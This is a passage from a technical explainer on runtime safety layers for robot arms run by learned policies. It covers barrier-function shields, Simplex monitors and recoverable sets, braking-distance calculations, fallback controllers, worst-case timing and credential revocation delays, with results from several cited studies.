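Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the software chooses the right obstacle and fits ellipsoids that completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. The proof is correct under those assumptions, but with AEGIS the gripper still hit the obstacle in many episodes.

Agarwal and Raghunathan list similar conditions for the multi-link shield. The hazard must stay still, the shield must have the hazard's exact shape and position, and the arm must start in a safe state. The arm must also follow the model in continuous time, and the quadratic program must always have a solution. The working system meets none of these conditions reliably, so the researchers present the drop in collisions as an experimental result, not a mathematical guarantee.

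Better cameras alone would not eliminate the collisions. When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave the shield the hazard's exact shape and true motion from the simulator, collisions in the condition where the hazard moves 300 mm away fell only from 22.44% to 18.43%. Possible causes of the remaining collisions are that the shield holds each command for 50 ms, only approximates the motion of the links and has no term for the hazard's speed. These tests use the worked example's settings (α = 10 per second, a hazard speed of 50 mm/s and 50 ms steps), so a hazard moving straight towards the arm would overlap it by about 5 mm even if its position were measured perfectly.

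The program can also have no solution. Suppose the gripper is 2 cm from a box on its right, and a hand 2 cm to its left is approaching at 0.5 m/s. With the speed term included, the box limits the gripper to 0.2 m/s to the right, but the hand requires it to move right at 0.3 m/s or more, so no speed satisfies both constraints.

In that situation, Agarwal and Raghunathan's implementation records the event and executes the policy's original command, so the shield fails open when the arm may be closest to a collision. They leave a safe fallback to future work. A Simplex monitor works by handing control to such a fallback.

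Some shields instead use a slack variable, which lets the program break a constraint by a small amount. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which applies a barrier filter to a whole action chunk at once, includes one when it describes the standard program. If the two constraints above share a slack of 0.05 m/s, the gripper can move right at 0.25 m/s. With slack, the program always has a solution, but the arm approaches both the box and the hand faster than the barrier condition allows.

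Distance barriers also don't limit force. According to *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026), filters of this kind don't predict contact forces or how pushed objects move. A distance-based shield could keep the packing arm away from a hand, but it would not limit the arm to 45 N against the box, which the arm has to touch. Enforcing that limit requires a force measurement or a model of the contact.

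### Confident action on a wrong picture of the world

A shield calculates h from estimated positions. Suppose the gripper is 1 cm from a hand, but the camera software puts the distance at 4 cm. If the shield permits 0.4 m/s toward the hand, the gripper would travel 2 cm in one 50 ms step, enough to hit the hand. The shield would calculate that 2 cm of clearance remained and report no fault.

Or, who heads the company STATE16, calls this a silent failure. The system approves an action that it would have rejected with the true state and keeps running as if nothing were wrong. The term also covers actions that the system approves on insufficient evidence, even if they turn out to be harmless.

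Or's example is a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s. The system takes 0.25 s to react, the robot brakes at 1.6 m/s² and the site wants a margin of 0.2 m. The distance it needs is

d = 1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

A pallet blocks the robot's view, so its sensors can confirm only 0.8 m of free space. An old map still shows the aisle as clear. If the software relies on the map, the planner's shortcut passes every check, because the instruction is harmless and the speed is normal for an empty aisle.

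One defence is to test each command against the worst state consistent with the evidence. If the packing arm's clearance is 4 cm with a possible error of 1 cm, the shield should assume 3 cm and permit 0.3 m/s. This works only if the error estimate is right. In 6 of Agarwal and Raghunathan's 624 episodes with the 300 mm escape, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name for the hazard, so the shield guarded a different object. This defence would not have helped in those episodes, and the overall collision rate did not reveal the problem.

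The accuracy a shield needs depends on its design. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards, moving the hazard's ellipsoid 25 mm from its fitted position preserved 92% of the reduction in collisions, and moving it 50 mm preserved 73%. Bolla found far less tolerance for error in a filter that predicts the outcome of each action chunk the policy proposes by running it in an exact copy of the simulator. If the copy predicts a violation, such as pushing an unrelated object by more than 5 mm or a contact force above 200 N, the filter tries 15 other chunks from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations.

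With exact positions, Bolla's filter raised the share of safe episodes for π0.5 by 11.5 percentage points on one group of LIBERO tasks. Adding random position errors with a median of 3.18 mm removed 70% of that gain. On a group of longer tasks, the same errors removed 34% of the gain. The multi-link shield's result may differ because a padded ellipsoid can absorb an error of a few centimetres, while Bolla's filter has to choose between very similar movements.

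A low median error can also be misleading. Bolla tested software that located unrelated objects from images with a median error of 0.56 mm. Its errors on the objects the robot was handling were larger, with one in ten above 19.5 mm. At a quarter of the decisions, these errors made it appear that the robot had already broken a rule. Because the filter looks for new violations, it could no longer raise an alarm about that rule.

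Bolla trained networks to predict violations. In tests, they were good at recognising dangerous situations but barely better than chance at ranking the actions available in a given situation. A warning from such a network could be a reasonable basis for slowing the robot down, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a different action.

### Keeping a safe way forward open

Sometimes none of the actions a policy proposes are safe. In the first group of LIBERO tasks, when π0.5 proposed an unsafe chunk of actions, Bolla generated 64 alternatives, and in 43% of cases none of them was safe. Bolla's filter then tries simple fallback movements, such as lifting the gripper. A shield that acted earlier might have avoided this situation.

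A shield can also prevent a collision but leave the task unfinished. On the stationary SafeLIBERO scenes, the arm avoided the hazard but failed at its task in 1.50% of episodes without a shield and 21.94% with all five ellipsoids. Many of the prevented collisions therefore became harmless failures. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) explains that this can happen because the command closest to the policy's proposal may be a poor one for the task.

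Corsi and colleagues reduce the need for corrections by splitting the policy into two networks. A large network interprets images and instructions. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the final action from the large network's output and simple sensor readings, such as distances from a laser scanner. The small network is simple enough that software can check it before deployment, region by region, to see whether its actions stay within the safety rules. The check covers every possible output of the large network, so it still holds if the large network misreads an image. The shield then has to act only in regions that did not pass. The combination produced no safety violations in their simulated navigation tasks, but it still needs correct sensor readings.

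Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, address the future directly with a method they call Feasible-Future Decoding, published in October 2026. They describe a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. In its simplest form, their ideal rule scores an action a as

score(a) = π(a) × P(safe completion | a)

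where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The other factor is the probability that the same policy will go on to finish the task safely.

Suppose the packing arm can reach the box from the left or from above. The policy gives the left approach a probability of 0.7, but a shelf makes it hard for the arm to get out again, and only 10% of these attempts end safely. The approach from above has a probability of 0.3 and ends safely 60% of the time. Multiplying each approach's probability by its rate of safe endings gives scores of 0.07 for the left and 0.18 for above, so the rule chooses the approach from above, although both first movements may be equally safe.

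Calculating the second factor exactly would mean simulating many possible futures before each action. The practical version, VICS-G, estimates it from recent events, such as repeated failed moves. It normally lets the policy act, but steps in when the policy is about to repeat a move that failed or was linked to a collision, or when the action would break certain other rules. It then ranks up to 12 of the policy's most likely actions.

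Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G in simulated homes on three kinds of task, with two versions of the policy for each. It reduced the average number of unsafe events by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. A comparison method that accounted only for immediate safety had fewer unsafe events in all six settings, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points, partly because it ended episodes early. In one episode where the robot had to find an apple, the original policy failed with 23 unsafe events, the comparison method stopped after 3 without reaching the apple, and VICS-G reached it with 11.

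The estimate of the future accounts for only part of this improvement. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of VICS-G, violations were higher in five of the six settings, but the robot did better without it in the sixth. VICS-G also lacks the kind of guarantee a barrier function can offer. If a dead end doesn't trigger the initial check, the robot carries out the action without considering alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

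## How does a Simplex monitor take control from a learned policy?

The multi-link shield carries out the policy's original command when the shield's constraints conflict. A Simplex monitor is meant to hand control to a simpler, trusted controller before such a conflict occurs.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this architecture in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, explains that it is appealing because the combined system keeps the safety of one controller and gains the features of the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the architecture as the runtime layer for robots and vehicles that rely on large AI models.

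### Sha's three parts

The Simplex architecture has a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a rule that switches between them. The high-performance controller, which at the packing station is the VLA model, may be too complicated for anyone to verify. The high-assurance controller is the fallback controller. It can do much less, perhaps only brake the arm, but engineers can analyse everything it does.

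*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that nobody has proved correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks whether the result is in order, which takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

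Software often can't tell whether a robot's command is the right one for the task, so the monitor checks only the state that the command would lead to. If the fallback controller could still recover from that state, the monitor allows the command, even if it seems odd.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should always stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

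A spare copy of the policy would be a poor fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated software is still vulnerable to design faults shared by every copy, and that such faults are common in learned components. For example, three copies of one VLA model would probably misread the same image in the same way.

The fallback also has to keep working when the policy's software fails. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switch, and that both always run on time. If the policy and the fallback share a computer, the policy's program could use up all the memory and disable them both.

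### The recoverable set

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while the robot is still in the recoverable set, which contains the states from which that controller can reach safety. Switching at the edge of the permitted zone is too late. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo compares it to braking a car just before it hits a wall.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give an exact definition. Let U be the set of unsafe states, β(s) the fallback's command in state s, and f(s, a) the state that follows when the robot carries out command a. The recoverable set R is the largest set that meets two conditions:

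- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

Under the second condition, the fallback can keep the robot in R indefinitely. A gripper 1 cm inside the edge of zone A and moving outwards at 0.5 m/s isn't in an unsafe state yet. But if the brakes can't stop it within 1 cm, its state is outside R.

The monitor takes control from the policy when the policy proposes a command a that would put f(s, a) outside R. Phan and colleagues list several ways to test this. The monitor can simulate one step ahead, calculate all the states the robot might reach in that step, or use a smaller version of R that leaves room for one bad command.

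### How late the monitor can switch

For a robot that approaches a boundary in a straight line, the test is a short formula. Suppose the gripper moves towards the edge of zone A at speed v, the monitor checks every T seconds, and the fallback controller brakes with deceleration a.

If the monitor lets the policy continue, the gripper travels vT before the next check. The fallback then needs v/a seconds to stop the arm. The average speed during braking is v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2a). Both distances have to fit into the remaining space d:

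vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d

At 0.5 m/s, with a period of 50 ms and braking at 2 m/s², the arm needs

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.025 + 0.0625 = 0.0875 m

The limit is therefore 8.75 cm. If a check finds less space than that, the monitor must switch immediately. The table shows a gripper moving towards the edge at a constant 0.5 m/s.

| Space left at the check | Space left after one more period | Braking distance | Result |
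|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cm | 10 cm | 6.25 cm | Policy continues |
| 10 cm | 7.5 cm | 6.25 cm | Policy continues |
| 7.5 cm | 5 cm | 6.25 cm | Fallback takes over |

After the switch at 7.5 cm, the gripper stops 1.25 cm before the edge. If the monitor had switched one check later, the gripper would have stopped 1.25 cm past the edge.

A policy that slows the arm by itself can work close to the boundary without triggering the fallback, because the rule still permits about 0.31 m/s with 4 cm left. The formula assumes that the arm's speed stays constant between checks. If the policy could accelerate the arm during that time, the monitor would have to use the highest speed the arm might reach before the next check.

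The limit must be larger if the obstacle is moving. After the last check at which the policy may continue, the arm takes up to 0.3 seconds to stop, including one period of 0.05 seconds before the next check and 0.25 seconds of braking. A hand approaching at 0.5 m/s covers 15 cm in that time, which raises the limit to 23.75 cm. The hand can still run into the arm after the arm has stopped.

The same rule applies when a policy outputs action chunks, but the monitor has to check each action just before it runs. An action that was recoverable when the policy computed the chunk may no longer be recoverable half a second later.

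### When the brakes are weaker than the model

The monitor calculates the braking distance from a deceleration that an engineer has entered. A heavier box or a worn brake can make the actual deceleration lower than that value. The next table shows what happens if the monitor assumes 2 m/s² and switches at 7.5 cm, as before.

| Actual braking | Braking distance | Where the gripper stops | Speed at the edge |
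|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 6.25 cm | 1.25 cm before the edge | Does not reach it |
| 1.5 m/s² | 8.3 cm | 0.8 cm beyond the edge | 0.16 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 12.5 cm | 5 cm beyond the edge | 0.32 m/s |

In the last case, the monitor and the fallback both work as designed, but the arm still leaves the zone. If it hit a hand at the zone's edge, and the hand was free to move, the collision model from ISO/TS 15066 would predict a force of about 65 N, well above the credential's 45 N limit.

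Engineers can guard against this by entering a pessimistic value. With 1 m/s², the monitor would switch at 15 cm instead of 8.75 cm, but it would also interrupt the policy when the brakes work perfectly. For systems without a precise model, such as some chemical processes, Foo suggests that engineers may have to find the recoverable set by experiment.

### Black-Box Simplex checks the backup plan at run time

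Sha's design depends on a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes a second approach that assumes nothing about the safety of the backup controller. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) introduced one such design, Black-Box Simplex. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) Black-Box Simplex treats both controllers as black boxes and checks each plan just before the robot would need it.

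At the packing station, one period would work like this:

1. The policy proposes a command for the next 50 ms.
2. The fallback controller proposes what to do afterwards, such as five braking commands of 50 ms each, which bring the arm from 0.5 m/s to a standstill.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. It checks that the arm stays in zone A and ends in a state where it can safely remain.
4. If the sequence passes, the arm carries out the policy's command, and the monitor stores the braking commands as a backup plan. If the sequence fails, the arm follows the plan that the monitor stored in the previous period.

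The stored plan starts from the arm's current state, so the arm always has a checked way to stop. If the fallback controller produces a bad braking plan in the next period, the arm is not in danger, because the monitor rejects that plan and uses the stored one. A poor fallback controller still makes the robot less useful, because the monitor may reject a harmless command from the policy when its accompanying braking plan is bad.

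This lets engineers use fallbacks that work well but are hard to verify. The researchers' simulations include groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, and teams of robots whose fallback repeatedly plans ahead using a model of their motion. The guarantee still depends on that model. If the simulation assumes the arm can brake at 2 m/s² but it can only brake at 1 m/s², the stored plan will pass the check and fail in practice.

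### Several fallbacks on a physical robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) tested a Simplex monitor that can choose among several fallbacks. The wheeled parcel-delivery robot in the test has to stay within 1 m of its planned path. It has two fallback controllers. The one that drives at 1 m/s can recover from more states, and the one that drives at 1.5 m/s usually returns to the path sooner.

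The recoverable set depends on how sharply the path bends. Before the robot drives, software calculates a separate set for each range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes for one controller. During the drive, the monitor uses only the sets for the bends ahead. This leaves the policy more freedom than a single set valid for every possible bend would.

The monitor predicts where the main controller's command would take the robot. If at least one fallback controller could recover from there, the main controller stays in control. Otherwise a fallback takes over, and the monitor may switch to a faster fallback during the recovery.

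In the first simulations, the robot moved exactly according to the equations used to calculate the sets. Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run. With a prediction of one 50 ms period, the robot stayed within the limit in all 1,000 runs of every configuration, although it came as close as 0.982 m. With both fallbacks available, the monitor let the robot drift slightly farther before switching, an average of 0.44 m compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the fallbacks alone.

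They then ran tests in the Gazebo simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise included, and finally on the physical robot. The table gives results for circular paths, again with deliberate faults. The Gazebo results cover each fallback separately, and the physical results also cover both together.

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Largest deviation in Gazebo | Largest deviation, physical robot | Interventions that broke the 1 m limit, physical robot |
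|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 of 48 |
| 250 ms | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 of 58 |
| 500 ms | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 of 129 |
| 750 ms | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 of 70 |

The prediction length that was sufficient in the equations failed badly on the road. A longer prediction makes the monitor switch earlier, which compensates for effects that the equations leave out. But Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trying several. The proof covers only the equations, so the physical result rests on testing. They want to add wheel slip and motor delays to the calculation.

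All three violations at 500 ms happened when the monitor had both fallbacks available and switched to the faster one during a recovery. Used alone, each fallback kept the physical robot within the limit at 500 ms. Engineers therefore also have to test the transitions that an extra fallback adds.

Finally, the monitor supervised a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 600 ms, the robot deviated by at most 0.41 m. Excluding the start and end of the track, the monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These runs show that the arrangement works with a learned policy, but three are too few to show how it performs when rare errors occur.

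### Replayed camera images

The braking rule also needs a correct distance. An attacker who replaces the live camera images with an old recording can make a blocked path look clear to both the policy and a monitor that uses the same camera.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack on a simulated UR5 arm that reaches for a target while a human arm moves nearby. The monitor switches controllers when there is enough evidence that the images are false, and it doesn't calculate a braking distance.

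To get that evidence, the software adds a small random movement, called a watermark, to each command. Live images should show the effect of this movement, whereas an old recording shows the effects of earlier ones. A neural network predicts how the images should change, and the monitor updates its estimated probability of an attack based on the difference between the predicted and observed changes. If the probability stays above 0.9 for long enough, a fallback controller slows the arm to a stop, using the arm's position and speed sensors instead of the camera.

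The robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 episodes without the switch and in none with it. The reported minimum clearance rose from 2.3 cm to 12.2 cm, and the robot's final speed fell from 0.14 m/s to almost zero.

In a separate test, the detector recognised 29 of 30 attacks after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. It recognised none when the watermark was absent. At the packing station's speed of 0.5 m/s, an arm would travel about 61 cm during that delay, so the same detector might react too late there. It also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 episodes without an attack.

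The method assumes that the attacker can't observe the watermark or falsify the arm's own sensors. Parameshwaran and colleagues don't claim a formal safety guarantee and haven't yet tested a physical robot. They also plan to study what happens when the person keeps moving after the robot has stopped.

### Switching compared with continuous correction

With the same brakes, a runtime shield slows the arm earlier and more gently than a Simplex monitor does, and the arm can often go on working. The example shield with α = 10 assumed that the arm reaches each new speed at once. At 0.5 m/s, it would require a deceleration of 5 m/s², but the fallback provides only 2 m/s². To stay within that limit, α can be at most 4, and at that value the shield begins to slow the arm 12.5 cm from the edge. The Simplex monitor permits full speed for longer, but then ends the movement.

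Jäger and colleagues note that, near a boundary, tiny changes in the robot's state can rapidly switch a shield's constraint on and off. This chattering makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. A shield may also have to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every period. With a Simplex monitor, engineers can do most of the difficult calculation in advance, but they need a fallback with a known recoverable set.

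The two methods can also work together. A shield could handle ordinary corrections, and a Simplex monitor could take over when the shield finds no solution or the arm is about to leave the recoverable set.

Neither method detects a wrong destination. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty orders, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and other local driving risks detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor. A different monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the figure to 73%. The hospital robot that goes to Station 103 would also pass the ordinary Simplex check.

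### Needless stops and the return of control

If a monitor stopped the packing arm every few minutes, it would prevent many collisions, but the arm would get little packing done. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should report both the collision rate and how often the fallback takes over. False alarms can have trivial causes. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, a small jump in the planned path when the navigation software recalculated it triggered one brief intervention.

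After a switch to the fallback controller, a person or a program has to decide when the learned policy may resume control. In the traditional design, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback stays in control permanently. This is safe, but it means that every false alarm ends the task.

If the monitor returns control as soon as the state is recoverable again, the policy may immediately trigger another switch. This could happen if the monitor takes over at 8.75 cm and hands back control at 8.8 cm. Phan and colleagues propose that the monitor either wait until the robot is well away from the switching boundary, or simulate the policy for some time ahead and return control only if no new switch would follow. Neither option weakens the safety guarantee, because the monitor still checks every command.

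The policy may still repeat its mistake when the same scene recurs. Phan and colleagues retrain the policy while the fallback is in control, penalizing each command that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. They tested this on systems such as a simulated rover and an artificial pancreas. Retraining a VLA model with billions of parameters during a work shift would be much harder.

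*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA model unchanged and saves safe positions during the task. When a separate network predicts a collision or a dropped object, the arm moves back to a recent safe position and the policy tries again from there. In tests on 24 simulated and three physical tasks, this reduced hazards by roughly 70% without lowering task success. Because the warning comes from a learned network, the method lacks the guarantee that a verified Simplex monitor provides.

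### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping is a good fallback for an empty arm on a solid base, but it is less suitable for an arm that is holding something. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) warns that cutting the power may release a load, so the fallback may need to keep the gripper powered while the arm slows down. Braking harder to stop in a shorter distance can also shake the load loose. Braking at 10 m/s² makes a 1 kg box pull on the gripper with a force of 10 N, about equal to its weight.

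Aircraft can't stop in flight. Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, falls back on a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

A walking robot may fall if it freezes in the middle of a step. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, use a fallback that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. They define the value of a state x as the probability that this manoeuvre succeeds from there:

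V(x) = P(robot reaches the stance in time, without a fall or other failure | stop begins in x)

If engineers require the stopping manoeuvre to succeed 95% of the time, a state from which it would succeed only 90% of the time is outside the recoverable set. The monitor should trigger the stop before the robot reaches that state.

Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for a humanoid, so Sun and colleagues simulate many stops and train a network to predict the outcome. They concentrate the simulations on states near the boundary, where the network is most likely to misclassify an unsafe state as safe. They have used the monitor on a physical Unitree G1 robot, but only for a known task and environment.

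Sometimes a robot can no longer avoid falling. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) describes a controller for humanoid acrobatics with two fallbacks. One returns the robot to a standing position, and the other makes it fall in a way that protects its head and hands. In simulation, using only the first fallback led to the fewest falls, but the robot hit its head in 5% of episodes. When the controller chose between the two fallbacks at each alarm, the robot fell more often but hit its head in only 2.2% of episodes. On a physical robot, the full controller succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. In four trials, it first tried to recover the robot's balance and then switched to the protective fall, which worked three times.

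## How quickly must a limit act, and which layers are fast enough?

At 0.5 m/s, the packing arm moves half a millimetre every millisecond. A runtime shield or a Simplex monitor can check a command while the arm moves a few millimetres. If the manager withdraws a credential, the news may take a minute to reach the verifier, and the arm can travel a total of 30 m in that time.

Each distance in the table is the delay multiplied by 0.5 m/s. Agarwal and Raghunathan timed the multi-link shield and the π0.5 policy on a Dell XPS 14 laptop, and Jäger and colleagues timed the Simplex monitor on their delivery robot. The emergency-stop times come from Universal Robots (2018) and apply to an older generation of arms. For current arms, Universal Robots specifies a maximum time for switching to the Reduced limits.

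| Step | Time | Hardware | Travel at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex decision, average | 0.0281 ms | Intel Core i7-12700TE | 0.014 mm |
| Credential verification, Ratify | Under 1 ms | Not stated | Under 0.5 mm |
| Multi-link shield, 99th percentile | 2.2 ms | Intel Core Ultra X7 358H, CPU | 1.1 mm |
| Simplex decision, longest observed | 4.13 ms | Intel Core i7-12700TE | 2.1 mm |
| One control period, shield or Simplex | 50 ms | Both systems above | 2.5 cm |
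| π0.5 call, shortened | 177.3 ms | Intel Core Ultra X7 358H, integrated GPU | 8.9 cm |
| π0.5 call, as released | 343 ms | Intel Core Ultra X7 358H, integrated GPU | 17 cm |
| Emergency stop, realistic maximum | 300 to 400 ms | UR3, UR5 and UR10 | Up to 20 cm |
| Switch to Reduced limits | Up to 500 ms | Current Universal Robots arms | Up to 25 cm |
| Emergency stop, worst case | 1,250 ms | UR3, UR5 and UR10 | Up to 63 cm |
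| Withdrawn credential, polled once a minute | Up to 60 s | Any | Up to 30 m |

The distances for stops are upper bounds, because the arm slows down during the stop.

Ratify Protocol doesn't name a processor for its figure of under a millisecond, but the project's other documentation says verifying one hybrid signature takes about 0.4 ms on a PC. A request under the manager's and the operator's credentials needs three verifications, one for each credential and one for the signed challenge. Together they take about 1.2 ms, slightly more than the advertised time. A small robot processor 50 times slower would need about 60 ms. If the arm stands still during the check, the packing station loses time but the arm moves no farther.

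DDS Security in ROS 2 checks permissions mainly when programs connect to each other, then takes a little time to authenticate or encrypt each message. That time depends on the processor, the message size and the chosen protection, so engineers need to measure it on the robot itself, with the network as busy as it will be in use.

### What a stopping time includes

A manufacturer's stopping time covers only part of the delay between a person approaching and the arm stopping. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* measures stopping time from the moment the stop signal is generated, so it excludes the time a scanner or camera needs to detect the person.

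Suppose a scanner takes 100 ms to detect someone and the packing arm then needs 300 ms to stop. The arm travels 5 cm at full speed before it starts braking and, if it brakes evenly, another 7.5 cm. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in the same 400 ms. The person's movement therefore accounts for most of the distance the scanner has to cover, and slowing the arm further would reduce it only a little.

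Stopping times also vary between joints. Elibot's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance* gives figures for immediate power-off stops of an arm carrying its maximum payload of 6 kg with its joints turning at 180° per second.

| Joint | Stopping time | Angle travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 210 ms | 0.21 rad |
| Shoulder | 500 ms | 0.60 rad |
| Elbow | 350 ms | 0.21 rad |

Elibot tested the shoulder and elbow while the arm was moving downwards, so the brakes had to work against gravity. A gripper 0.8 m from the shoulder's axis would start that test at about 2.5 m/s, five times the packing arm's speed, and would travel 48 cm along an arc as the joint turned 0.60 rad. Doosan warns that moving several joints at once can lengthen the stopping distance further, an effect not included in a table of single-joint results.

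According to Universal Robots, a site that uses the stopping-time and stopping-distance limits on a current arm doesn't need to re-measure the arm's stopping performance periodically.

### Why the slowest case matters more than the average

A person can be hurt the one time a check is late, even if a million earlier checks were on time. Engineers therefore need an upper bound on the delay, which can be far above the average.

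Jäger and colleagues recorded 81,749 decisions by their Simplex monitor. The slowest took 4.13 ms, 147 times the average. At one decision every 50 ms, the record covers about 68 minutes. An eight-hour shift contains 576,000 decisions. If they resembled the recorded ones, about seven could be expected to take longer than 4.13 ms, and the record doesn't show how much longer. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap between the average and the slowest case.

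The shield's 2.2 ms figure has a similar weakness because it is a 99th percentile. One step in a hundred takes longer, which at 20 steps per second is about once every five seconds.

The policy's timing makes an average even more misleading. Agarwal and Raghunathan's system calls the policy once for every ten actions, runs the shield at every step and updates the hazard's position at every fifth. Dividing the cost among the steps gives

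177.3/10 + 2.0 + 3.1/5 ≈ 20.3 ms

per 50 ms period, which suggests that the laptop is idle more than half the time. But the policy's 177.3 ms arrive all at once. If the software waits for each call to finish, the robot gets no new action for more than three control periods at the end of every chunk.

Universal Robots published both kinds of figure for its 2018 arms. One emergency-stop function had a "reliable and realistic maximum" of about 300 ms for the UR3 and 400 ms for the larger arms, but only a Category 2 design. The other had the stronger Category 3 design and a worst case of 1,250 ms. That worst case assumes that monitoring fails on every joint at once while the arm moves at maximum speed, and that the system removes power after 524 ms. In those 524 ms, the packing arm would travel 26 cm even at 0.5 m/s. An engineer who relies on the Category 3 function has to plan for 1,250 ms,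 even if the worst case is rare.

Software with no proven upper bound on its response time can still have a deadline. For example, a separate timer could hand control to the fallback controller if the Simplex monitor has not responded within 10 ms. At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 5 mm in that time, so the braking-distance rule must allow that much extra space. The timer shouldn't depend on the monitor's program, because it has to keep running if that program hangs.

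Some designs make deadlines easier to meet. Jäger and colleagues' monitor mostly looks up whether the predicted state is in a precomputed set. They point out that a shield's worst-case running time is hard to bound when the robot's equations are more complicated. Some Black-Box Simplex designs treat a timeout as a failed check and follow the stored plan.

### How an action chunk outlives its camera image

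A policy call delays the next action and increases the time between the image the policy used and each action in the chunk.

Agarwal and Raghunathan's policy returns ten actions of 50 ms each. If the camera takes an image at time zero, the first action begins at 177 ms and the tenth ends at 677 ms. At 0.5 m/s, the arm could move 25 cm during those 500 ms of action. A hand moving at the same speed could cover 34 cm in the full 677 ms without affecting any of the ten actions. With the original 343 ms call, the tenth action would end 843 ms after the image, and the hand could cover 42 cm.

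Software can remove the pause between chunks by starting the next call while the arm is still moving, but the new chunk will still rely on an image at least 177 ms old when its first action begins.

To shorten the call, Agarwal and Raghunathan removed an unused camera input, reserved less space for the instruction and halved the number of steps in which the network turns noise into actions, all without changing the network's parameters. With the shield active and the hazard moving 300 mm away, collisions hardly changed, but task success fell by 4.17 percentage points. The choice of processor affected the call time more than these changes did. The shortened call took 446 ms on the laptop's neural processing unit and 7.8 seconds on its CPU, long enough for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s to travel 3.9 m.

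The shield reduces the danger because it checks each action against the robot's measured state just before the robot carries it out. It uses newer information about the hazard than the policy does, although it updates the hazard's position only every 250 ms.

Updating more often than once a second didn't help in Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests. Collision rates stayed between about 23% and 25% at intervals from 50 ms to one second, rose to 28% at two seconds, and at four seconds were almost as high as with no updates. This is probably because the hazard moved at only 50 mm/s. In one second it covered 5 cm, about the same as the tracker's position error. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers 5 cm in 100 ms, so an interval of 250 ms could be too long near people.

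### Three delays in a credential

When the manager changes what the arm may do, three delays determine when the change takes effect: checking the signature, notifying the verifier of withdrawn credentials, and sending the new limit to whatever controls the motion.

Checking the signature takes about a millisecond on a PC. Making this ten times faster would save about half a millimetre of travel, which is negligible compared with the 30 m the arm can move between checks if the verifier checks for withdrawn credentials once a minute. The signature on a withdrawn credential remains mathematically valid, so checking it faster or more often can't reveal the withdrawal.

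Ratify's advertised time assumes that the verifier contacts nobody during the check. The verifier can then learn about withdrawals only from data that it already holds. Ratify's code provides two ways to supply them:

- The issuer signs a list of withdrawn credentials. Verifiers download it, keep it for a short time and then download it again.
- The issuer sends each new withdrawal to subscribed verifiers as a signed message. Ratify Protocol intends this for verifiers that need the news in less than a second, which limits the arm to under 50 cm of travel at 0.5 m/s. The messages carry consecutive numbers, so a verifier that receives number 8 after number 6 knows that it missed one and can download the full list.

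The application also has to connect one of these sources to the verifier. If it connects none, the Go code skips the revocation check. An older connection method can return only "withdrawn" or "not withdrawn", so a developer has to choose which one to return when the network fails. The newer method can return an error, and the verifier then rejects the request.

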